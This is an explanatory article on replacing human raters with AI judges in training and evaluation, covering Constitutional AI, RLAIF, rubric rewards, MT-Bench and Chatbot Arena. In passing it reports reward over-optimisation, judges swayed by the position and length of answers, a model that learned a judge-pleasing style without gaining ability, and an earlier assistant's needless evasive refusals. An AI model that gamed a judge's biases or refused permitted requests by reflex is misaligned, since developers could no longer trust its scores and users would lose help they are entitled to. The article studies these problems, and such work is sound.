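# Replacing Human Raters with AI Judges Once Agreement Thresholds Are Met

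## What does it mean to replace a human rater with an AI judge?

An AI judge is a language model that rates the outputs of AI systems in place of a human rater, someone developers paid to label, score or compare those outputs. The literature also calls the judge an LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), an autorater or a grader. Developers usually defend the replacement by showing that the judge's ratings agree with people's on a sample of cases. But a judge could agree with people on those cases without having captured what they mean by "helpful", "safe" or "well written".

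Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the practice as the use of language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. They write it as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here x is the item under evaluation and C is the context, usually a prompt with instructions. The sign ⊕ joins the two into one input, and P is the probability distribution from which the model generates text. The resulting verdict, E, may be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two items or a pick from a longer list. The intended standard can affect the verdict only through the instructions in C and what the model learned in training.

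### One question and two answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had people and language models rate the same chatbot answers. The 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, earned $20 for judging 20 questions. For one question, two chatbots, A and B, each had to write four headlines for an article about a discovery in renewable bio-energy. The headlines had to be catchy, scientifically accurate and careful with the ethical dilemmas of bio-energy. One of A's headlines began "The Ethics of Bio-Energy". B's were shorter and punchier, such as "Renewable Bio-Energy to Power Cities for the Next 100 Years".

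The rater saw both answers with a short instruction to judge them on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore their order, their length and the chatbots' names. Written criteria like these are called a rubric. The rater clicked a button for A, B or a tie. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, received almost the same instruction but had to give its verdict as a written code for A, B or a tie. Both were also asked for a short explanation.

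GPT-4 chose A, with the explanation that none of B's headlines dealt with the ethical dilemmas. The rater had voted differently. The website then showed the rater this explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Across all such disagreements, raters called GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

Those two figures may mean that the judge noticed things hurried raters missed, or that people defer to a fluent explanation when a website shows them one. The rubric could not have settled the matter in advance because it lists six qualities without ranking them, so whoever applies it must decide how to weigh a catchy headline against a careful one.

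### Two uses for a rating

Ratings like these can serve to train a model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and their choices are the human feedback. Developers then use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the usual form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

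$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made probable. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the score a proxy at best. Developers can keep raising it after the answers stop improving, which is called over-optimisation.

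An AI judge can enter this recipe at the start by making the comparisons, and its ratings are then AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the change as replacing the human probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ with an AI probability. The rest of the recipe can stay the same, but any systematic difference between the two probabilities passes into the reward model and then into the chatbot.

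The other use is evaluation, where ratings go into a report on how well the model does and don't change the model itself. A test scored by an AI judge is called a model-graded evaluation. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, is typical of current practice. It had too many responses for people to label, so an expert labelled 320 of them and a judge using the same codebook labelled the full set. A flaw in the judge would distort the study's findings, whereas in training it would become part of the chatbot's behaviour.

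### Why developers want to replace people

Cost comes up most often. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI preference label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge. Lambert estimates that by 2026 a human preference label cost $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading model cost less than a cent. By these estimates, human labels went from about 11 times the cost of AI labels to at least 100 times. Lambert observes that this difference let many researchers experiment who could not afford to before.

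Human raters are also slow. Zheng and colleagues regarded human evaluation as the gold standard but called it "exceptionally slow and costly". A team comparing many versions of a model during development can't wait for a new round of human ratings each time.

Consistency is a weaker argument for AI judges than it looks. Gu and colleagues list inconsistency among the faults of human experts, and Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human data is high-noise and low-bias, while AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. Human noise tends to cancel out when developers average over many raters, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that a judge brings to every case. AI judges are not always low-noise, either. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran the same judges several times over the same items. Llama 3.1's accuracy against human labels on a set of summarisation tests averaged 59.1% in single runs, with a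 standard deviation of about two points, and reached 61.4% when the label was decided by a vote across three runs.

Another reason to use an AI judge is to protect raters' welfare. Somebody has to read threats, abuse and instructions for violence before a model can learn to refuse them, and a judge can take over some of that reading. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced AI feedback as a training method, people still labelled which answers were more helpful, while a language model labelled which were less harmful. This division may not have been meant to protect raters.

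### The argument for replacement

Lower cost and higher speed are reasons to want a judge. They give no reason to trust one. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found four assumptions running through the literature: that language models can stand in for human judgment, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Trust in the judge depends on the assumptions about human judgment and capability, and the usual case for these comes down to a short argument:

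1. People's ratings express the standard that the developer intends.
2. The judge's ratings match people's on a sample of cases.
3. The sample represents the cases that the judge will rate later.
4. So the judge can take over from people.

The validation set is the sample of cases that both people and the judge have rated. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a judge to find rule violations in model responses, and its validation set held 90 items. Six annotators labelled 30 items each, so every item had two human labels. The judge gave the same label as the annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time. Both percentages are raw agreement, the share of identical labels. The study also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches due to chance. The usual benchmark is human-human agreement, the rate at which people match each other, and the judge did about as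 well as another person by that measure.

Each premise can fail separately. Whether people's ratings express the intended standard depends on who the raters were, what instructions they had and whether they understood them the same way. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that most validation of judges rests on "convergent validity", the idea that a new measure is sound if it correlates with one already known to be sound. If the human labels are poor, a close match with them proves little. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and expert on one set of labels, and 0.54 between two experts. The judge matched an expert nearly as well as a second expert did, but the experts themselves did not apply the labels very consistently.

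Whether the judge matches people on the sample depends on what the agreement figure measures, which biases a high figure can hide, and where the replacement threshold is set. That threshold is the level of agreement or the statistical test at which people stop rating. *AltRA-Test* (2026) applied one such test to 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset, and the judge passed in 71 of them. Developers who skip the test are therefore assuming that their judge would pass, which is often false.

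The premise that the sample represents later cases is the hardest to check in advance. The agreement figure does not cover kinds of cases that are missing from the validation set. Such cases arise when users change their habits or developers build a different sort of system. Training against a judge can also produce them, because it rewards whatever outputs the judge overrates, including outputs that no rater has seen. It therefore matters where judges and people diverge on unfamiliar material and what happens when developers optimise a system against its judge.

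The step from agreement to replacement needs its own defence, because a judge might match people's labels for reasons unrelated to theirs. Agreement on past cases would then not show that the judge had learned their standard. A developer can also replace people only in part, by letting the judge decide most cases and passing the rest to a person. This is called deferral, and it requires deciding which cases people should still see. Developers came to accept this argument in training and evaluation partly for historical reasons.

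### The formalisation gap

The formalisation gap is the difference between what people mean by a standard and what the written rule or trained judge measures. Measurement theory, a branch of social science, offers a way to locate it. Chehbouni and colleagues use four levels taken from the political scientists Adcock and Collier: a background concept with all the meanings people attach to it, a precise definition that researchers adopt, a scoring procedure, and the scores. The gap can arise between the concept and its definition, or between the definition and the procedure.

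An AI judge and the human raters it is compared with may be scoring different things under the same name, as happened with fluency in summaries. Annotators for SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, were told to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. They compared five summaries at once and scored them from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three later papers that tested judges against those ratings and reported results for "fluency". One redefined fluency to include spelling and word choice, on a scale of 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but named the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a word for halting speech. The third gave no definition.

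A more detailed rubric narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. One item requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which a judge can check by counting correctly. Another requires the answer to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". The rubric tags both as hard rules, but the second still leaves the reader to decide what counts as intrigue and mystery.

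Agreement figures may not show this gap. The human raters who label a validation set usually work from the same rubric as the judge, so if the rubric omits something that matters, both may ignore it and still agree perfectly.

### Two views of what human rating is for

On one view, human rating is data collection. Developers have a standard in mind, raters supply examples of it, and a model learns it from the examples. After that, more human labels would cost money and add nothing, so developers may stop collecting them. This view is more evident in what researchers do than in what they argue. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks. The AI judges passed a statistical test of whether a model can replace a member of an annotation group. The paper treats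 this result as confirmation that the judges could "reliably substitute for human annotation" in its comparisons.

The rival view is that some standards can never be fully handed over to an AI judge. Lambert holds that capturing complex human values in a single reward function is effectively impossible, partly because people's preferences change over time and depend on how a choice is presented. He also predicts that AI feedback will never fully replace human data, even for evaluation. This prediction is less well supported than his claim about values. He notes that companies treat human data as a major competitive advantage, but grants that nobody has fully established in which domains AI feedback does better.

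Many practices fall between these two views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of Constitutional AI as keeping people involved "in only the most necessary aspects", chiefly writing the principles that a model then applies. This assumes that a written principle conveys enough of what its writers meant for the model to judge cases they never discussed. Each view may also be right about different standards. In the museum rubric, counting artefacts seems like a task a developer can hand over permanently, but judging the sense of mystery seems much less so.

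On the data-collection view, developers can let the human raters go once a judge has passed its test. On the rival view, they should still keep some, because the standard may shift or a case may come up that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric.

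## How did AI feedback come to replace human feedback in training?

Before AI feedback, models were trained on human preferences, a method Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2017. Other researchers used it to teach language models to summarise in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022, in OpenAI's InstructGPT. They asked people for comparisons because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, people can often choose between two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one. Even then, people supplied only tens of thousands of comparisons, and a reward model trained on them scored everything else. *Constitutional AI*, a December 2022 paper by Anthropic's researchers, noted this and described using a language model to supply some of the comparisons too.

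### Constitutional AI

The Anthropic team's previous assistant, trained on crowdworkers' comparisons, often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. The team traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. To correct it with human feedback, they would have needed new instructions and new labels. If a model applied written principles instead, they could change the objective by editing the principles. An AI judge that closely matched the old labels would not have helped, because it would also have rewarded evasion.

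In the first stage of the method, the researchers gave 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers to a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a language model generated the rest. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it generates a critique that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They next instruct it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hack. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and rewriting, each using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

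The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when asked to rewrite without a critique. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, but that benefit is doubtful if the rewrites hardly depend on them.

The AI judge, which Anthropic called the feedback model, enters at the second stage. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to a harmful prompt. The judge receives the conversation, one of 16 principles and the two answers, laid out as a multiple-choice question with options A and B. One principle asks for the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be likelier to give. The researchers then read off the probability that the judge assigns to each option and rescale the two so that they add up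 to one:

$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favour of A. These graded labels gave much better results than all-or-nothing votes. The researchers suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning options it rated at 75% were right about 75% of the time.

The researchers also tried letting the judge reason step by step before answering. Its probabilities were then almost always close to 0 or 1, and a chatbot trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a probability near 1 for answer A became a label of 0.6. They chose this range based on the trained chatbot's behavior and did not claim that 0.6 was closer to what people thought.

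The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. People also contributed the principles and a few worked examples for the judge's prompt, and the researchers said the principles were chosen in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They expected that AI labels could eventually cover helpfulness too, but left that for later work.

Before any of this training, the team had checked whether language models could recognise the better of two answers. They used 438 pairs of answers and decided themselves which answer in each pair was better. About half the pairs were new and deliberately subtle, because models already scored well over 90% on the older ones. The team compared reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models answering multiple-choice questions. Larger models did better, and so did models that reasoned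 first. The researchers concluded that AI evaluations were becoming competitive, and that models larger than their main chatbots, which had 52 billion parameters, would probably match the reward models trained on human labels. They offered this as motivation for the method, not as a test that the judge had to pass.

The main evidence came later, when crowdworkers held conversations in which two models replied at every turn, and chose the better reply in more than 18,000 comparisons. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the chatbots trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were harmless. The human labels dated from before that instruction, so the crowdworkers were judging the human-feedback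 chatbot by a standard it hadn't been trained on. The result shows that developers can change the standard cheaply by writing a principle. The experiment could not show whether AI labels are better than human labels made under the same instructions.

### RLAIF

Researchers at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback with reinforcement learning from human feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used three tasks for which other groups had already published human comparisons: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. PaLM 2, a Google language model, relabelled the same pairs. For each task, the team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a small chatbot against each.

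The labeller's prompt starts with an instruction, sometimes followed by worked examples, and then gives the text and two candidate summaries. It ends with "Preferred Summary=", so that the next word has to be 1 or 2. The probabilities of those two words become the label, much as in Anthropic's method. The short version of the instruction only asks which summary is better. The long version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, as a handbook for human annotators would. For summaries, the best results came from using the long version and having the model write an explanation first. Worked examples reduced agreement with people on this task, from 77.4% with none to 69.8% with eight.

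The order of the candidates also affected the verdict. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position again in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged:

$$p_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{"1"} \mid A \text{ first}) + P(\text{"2"} \mid B \text{ first})\right]$$

If the labeller gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes first, summary A gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which average to 0.5. Averaging turns a preference for a position into a tie, but it cannot recover the verdict that an unbiased judge would have given.

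The team measured the labeller's raw agreement with the human annotators on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For summaries, agreement was 78.0%, which they compared with an earlier estimate that people agreed with each other on 73–77% of pairs in that dataset. The comparison favours the labeller because the researchers had kept only the pairs on which the annotators were highly confident, while the human estimate covered the unfiltered dataset.

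The table shows this agreement alongside two later measurements. Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out human comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. For the last column, human evaluators ranked the finished chatbots' answers or, for harmlessness, rated each answer separately.

| Task | Labeller's agreement with people | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Evaluators' verdict on the chatbots |
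|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% | AI-feedback chatbot preferred in 50% of pairs |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% | AI-feedback chatbot preferred in 52% of pairs |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% | 88% of answers harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, evaluators had no significant preference between the chatbot trained on AI feedback and the one trained on human feedback. On harmlessness, the one trained on AI feedback did better. Evaluators also preferred both to the model they had started from, partly because both wrote more. They chose the AI-feedback summaries over the starting model's 71% of the time, but those summaries averaged 164 characters, against 132 for the starting model's. After a statistical correction for length, the figure was 59%. The correction barely affected the comparison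 between AI and human feedback, since both chatbots wrote at similar length.

The experiment compared human labels from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected for their own purposes with AI labels from prompts that Google's team had tuned for agreement. It is good evidence that AI labels could replace those particular human labels, but a developer who trains annotators carefully for a new task might get a different result.

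The same paper introduced a variant that drops the reward model. An ordinary reward model learns from answers that the chatbot gave before training, so it becomes outdated as the chatbot changes. In direct RLAIF the judge scores every new answer itself during training. It rates the answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

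The team then rescaled this to run from −1 to 1. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. When the same small model instead supplied labels for a reward model, the figure was 68%. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the chatbot began as the same model, and evaluators still preferred the trained chatbot to the starting model in 66% of pairs.

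### Agreement and results as evidence

Neither Anthropic nor Google stated a level of agreement with human raters that an AI judge had to reach before replacing them. Google's team used agreement to choose among prompts for the judge. Both teams then relied on human evaluators' ratings of the finished chatbots to argue that the replacement worked.

Agreement with human raters and the results of training are different kinds of evidence, and Google's figures show how loosely they can be connected. Reward models trained on human labels matched people's choices more often on all three tasks than those trained on AI labels, but the chatbots trained with them were no better. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, about 15 points below the largest. Evaluators still preferred summaries from the chatbot trained on its labels to the starting model's 68% of the time,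 which was not significantly below the 71% for the largest. In another experiment, an increase in agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% went with a clear improvement, and evaluators preferred the summaries from the chatbot trained with the better labeller 59% of the time. Yet that chatbot's reward model was less accurate than the other's, at 74.2% against 77.9%. The researchers concluded that the real test of a reward model is to train with it and have people evaluate the outcome.

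A judge can be wrong about many individual answers and still improve a chatbot through training, as long as its errors aren't all biased in the same direction, which is a reason to look at the results of training. But good results don't show that the judge is right about any particular answer, and they only cover qualities that the evaluators noticed. If the judge and the evaluators both favour longer answers, training will produce longer answers and both will rate the chatbot as improved. The length correction suggests that something like this happened with the summaries.

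People also remained in the process, but they now rated finished chatbots at the end instead of labelling comparisons at the start. Even then, Google's team used a language model, along with a look at about a dozen examples, to pick which version of each chatbot the evaluators would see.

### Rubrics as rewards

Google's team advised that trained human experts should remain the gold standard for preference labels in medicine, law and employment. Two years later, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model with an AI judge applying rubrics that other language models had written. They started from a method used in mathematics and programming that needs neither human nor AI ratings. A program compares an answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and the result serves as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*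 (2026) observes that this works only where an answer can be checked in that way, which rules out most medical advice.

The team at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, therefore gave each prompt its own checklist. A language model read the prompt and a reference answer, written by experts or by a stronger model, and listed 7 to 20 criteria. It marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the judge and decided whether an answer met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

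$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight, which is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. On a checklist with one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the essential one still scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66. The researchers found such fixed sums brittle and got better results from a second version, in which the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall score.

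On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this second version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's ratings without any rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded this test, so the physicians' criteria were the main human check left on the finished model. The gain on the other test, GPQA-Diamond, was smaller at 7%, but it is more convincing because that test consists of multiple-choice science questions with known answers.

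The researchers also compared rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models. Training on human-written rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 34.8%, and training on AI-written ones led to 35.9%. When the AI-written rubrics were produced without reference answers, the score was only 32.0%. That was hardly better than the 31.7% from a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer and used no rubric, although the paper describes the difference as significant. Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers, which experts may still have to write. There is less reason for people to write the rubrics, at least on this test.

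When a judge works from a checklist, much of the standard is set before it sees an answer, so any formalisation gap is likely to start with whoever writes the criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes that such methods depend on the quality of those criteria. It also describes DR Tulu, a system that revises its rubrics during the model's training.

Such training has become cheap enough for a small team to try. In *Autorubric* (2026), a run on 402 prompts with expert-edited checklists cost about $12 in judge fees. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. On 81 prompts held back from training, perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. To test whether the gain depended on the judge, the researchers generated new answers and had a different model grade them. This check also showed a gain, but the researchers called it inconclusive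 because both the answers and the judge had changed.

### Constitutions and human labels in 2026

Gunjal and colleagues also tried judging the answers to every prompt by one list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. This list did worse than checklists written for each prompt because it missed what particular prompts required. A constitution is also general, so its principles have to be applied to particular answers. In 2022 Anthropic had the judge do this, using one short principle at a time.

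Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report published in July to accompany the model, now describes the later stages of training as aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. The company still hires workers through data platforms to choose between outputs, which it calls preference selection, and to carry out safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. The passage about these workers gives no numbers, and it does not explain which preferences they supply or how much weight their choices carry beside AI feedback. The card is also evidence only of Anthropic's practices, not those of OpenAI or Google.

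Anthropic therefore still used human labels in training, although it had shown how to do without some of them. The jobs on its list also go beyond producing labels. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* had warned that reducing the need for human feedback could make it easier for developers to release systems that people had not thoroughly tested and observed, and workers who try to provoke a model do some of that observing.

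## How did AI judges come to replace human raters in evaluation?

Until 2023, most tests of language models asked questions with one short correct answer, which a program could mark. These tests missed much of what users value in a chatbot. For example, Meta's LLaMA-13B had no training as an assistant, while Vicuna-13B was the same model further trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, LLaMA scored 47.0 and Vicuna 52.1. That modest difference barely reflected how strongly people preferred trained assistants in conversation. Zheng and colleagues, who had built Vicuna, wanted a test of open-ended conversation that didn't need new human ratings each time. They thought GPT-4 might stand in for people because developers had often trained such models on human feedback.

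### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

To check this, the researchers collected human votes in two ways. The first used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one, the model had to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence started with the letter A. Six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the questions, and 58 raters cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers counted these raters as experts because most were graduate students, but they assigned the questions at random, so a rater might have had no training in the subject. Raters could skip up to five questions and could see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions.

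Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better answer. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them. Visitors had no rubric, so each applied their own standard.

GPT-4 judged every pair of answers twice, once in each order. The researchers counted a win only when it chose the same answer both times, and they recorded anything else as a tie. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The table shows agreement with people on the first turn of MT-Bench and on Chatbot Arena. Guessing would match human verdicts 33% of the time with ties included and 50% without them.

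| Votes compared with people's | Agreement, ties included | Agreement, ties left out | Share of comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-4 | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| MT-Bench: Claude-v1 | 54% | 85% | 48% |
| MT-Bench: another person | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Chatbot Arena: Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The claim that AI judges match people comes largely from two figures in this table. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 66% and 63%, and on the follow-up questions they were 66% and 67%, so GPT-4 had no advantage there.

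Leaving out ties makes weak judges look strong. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, also reached 85% agreement on MT-Bench. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 23.8% of the time, against 65.0% for GPT-4. When a judge changes its verdict with the order, the comparison counts as a tie and is excluded, so the 85% covers only cases where the judge's verdict stayed the same. The researchers noticed that GPT-4's real advantage was giving a usable verdict more often.

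The human figure of 81% is also fairly easy to beat. Suppose that on every question nine people in ten prefer the same answer. Two people chosen at random then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 90% of the time. A judge can therefore beat human-human agreement just by avoiding unusual opinions. The researchers pointed out this problem and also compared both individual raters and GPT-4 with the majority vote. Excluding ties, individual raters matched the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 did so 85% of the time. The figure for raters is probably inflated, since each rater's own vote seems to count towards the majority.

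The researchers voted on some questions themselves. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them in 92% of 201 first-turn comparisons, while its agreement rate with the recruited raters was 85%. The researchers may have been more careful, but they had also written the judge's instructions and presumably shared an understanding of them that the recruited raters had to work out from the text.

Raters who disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its explanation called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases but wanted to change their vote in only 34%. In about 41% of cases, they accepted the explanation but kept their vote, so both verdicts seem defensible on those questions. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 might help people judge better. But they did not show opposing arguments to raters who had agreed with GPT-4, so they couldn't tell how many of those raters would also have changed their votes.

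GPT-4 was also a poor judge of maths, though its high average agreement hid this. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. One question asked for the total cost of some books, which was $280. GPT-4 worked this out correctly when asked separately, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and made an arithmetic slip that led to the same figure. Telling it to solve the problem before judging reduced failures to 6 of 20. Having it solve the problem in a separate step and then including that solution in the judge's prompt reduced them to 3.

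### Comparing close models

The 85% agreement rate is an average over pairs of models, some of which differ greatly in quality. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GPT-4 was also less sensitive to the order of the answers when the models were more unequal. It gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, but only 67.5% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1.

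Developers usually need a judge for close comparisons, such as this month's version of a model against last month's. The effect of lower agreement is easy to calculate if the judge's errors favour neither model. Let p be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the new version, and a the judge's rate of agreement with them. The judge then prefers the new version in a share q of comparisons:

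$$q = pa + (1-p)(1-a), \qquad q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If people prefer the new version 55% of the time and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever version they prefer, the judge will prefer the new version only 52% of the time. The lead over an even split shrinks from five points to two, so the developer needs about six times as many comparisons to detect it. Developers can often afford this because AI verdicts are cheap. But if the judge's errors favour one version, perhaps because it writes longer answers, the judge may choose the worse version, and extra comparisons will make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

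Two models can look alike to an AI judge but differ in other ways, as the researchers found with their own models. They trained one small Vicuna model on about 3,000 conversations with GPT-4 and another on their full set of about 125,000 conversations. GPT-4 scored them almost equally on MT-Bench, at 5.95 and 6.00 out of 10, but they scored 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU. The researchers concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style GPT-4 likes without teaching it much else. They recommended using judge-scored tests alongside exams with known answers.

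### From single verdicts to rankings

Developers soon began to check whether a judge's scores put models in the same order as human votes, instead of whether the judge matched people on each comparison. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, used this approach for Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. Across 20 leading models, the group reported 89.1% agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking and a cost of $25 per run.

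A judge can produce a good ranking even if it is often wrong about single answers, because unsystematic errors average out over many questions. Ranking agreement is therefore an easier test to pass than agreement on single answers. It suits a leaderboard, but it is weak evidence that a judge can be trusted with an individual verdict, such as whether one answer is safe.

LMSYS also warned against relying on Spearman correlation, a common way to compare two rankings, because it ignores the uncertainty in each model's position. It is also very forgiving of mistakes between neighbours. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, the formula is

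$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If a judge ranks 40 models but swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every model is one place out. The squared rank differences sum to 40, and the Spearman correlation with the correct ranking is still 0.996.

In 2026, Arena, the company that now runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to score a new model on the day it launches. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from the website, has the new model answer the same prompts, and scores both answers. It turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, which counts as a vote. Arena combines these votes with human votes on other models to calculate the new model's rank. The process takes less than an hour, while collecting enough human votes takes days.

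To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live human votes. This is a better test than most because the reward model had to rate systems that did not exist when its training votes were cast. However, those systems were only months newer, and Arena was testing its own product.

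Arena's figures for pairs of models are more informative than the correlation. AutoEval picked the better of two models every time when they were more than 15 points apart on Arena's scale, and over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart. Even live voting can't separate models within 5 points of each other, according to Arena. Arena recommends AutoEval for tasks such as shortlisting models before a full human evaluation.

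The company also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It attributes the gap to hard prompts and strong models, which often produce answers where none is clearly better. So the weakness Zheng and colleagues found in GPT-4 on close comparisons seems to have persisted in much stronger judges.

Arena still needs human votes when it uses AutoEval. It labels AutoEval's scores as automatic and updates them once enough human votes arrive. Arena describes human preferences as "a moving target" because what users consider a good answer changes over time, and the reward model needs recent votes to reflect those changes.

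### Grading professional work

OpenAI has tried to extend automatic grading to work that normally takes an expert to assess. For HealthBench, its medical test with rubrics written by physicians, it compared the AI judge's verdicts with those of physicians. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its test of professional work, relies much more on people. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks, which come from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, although they could sometimes recognize the model's work by its style.

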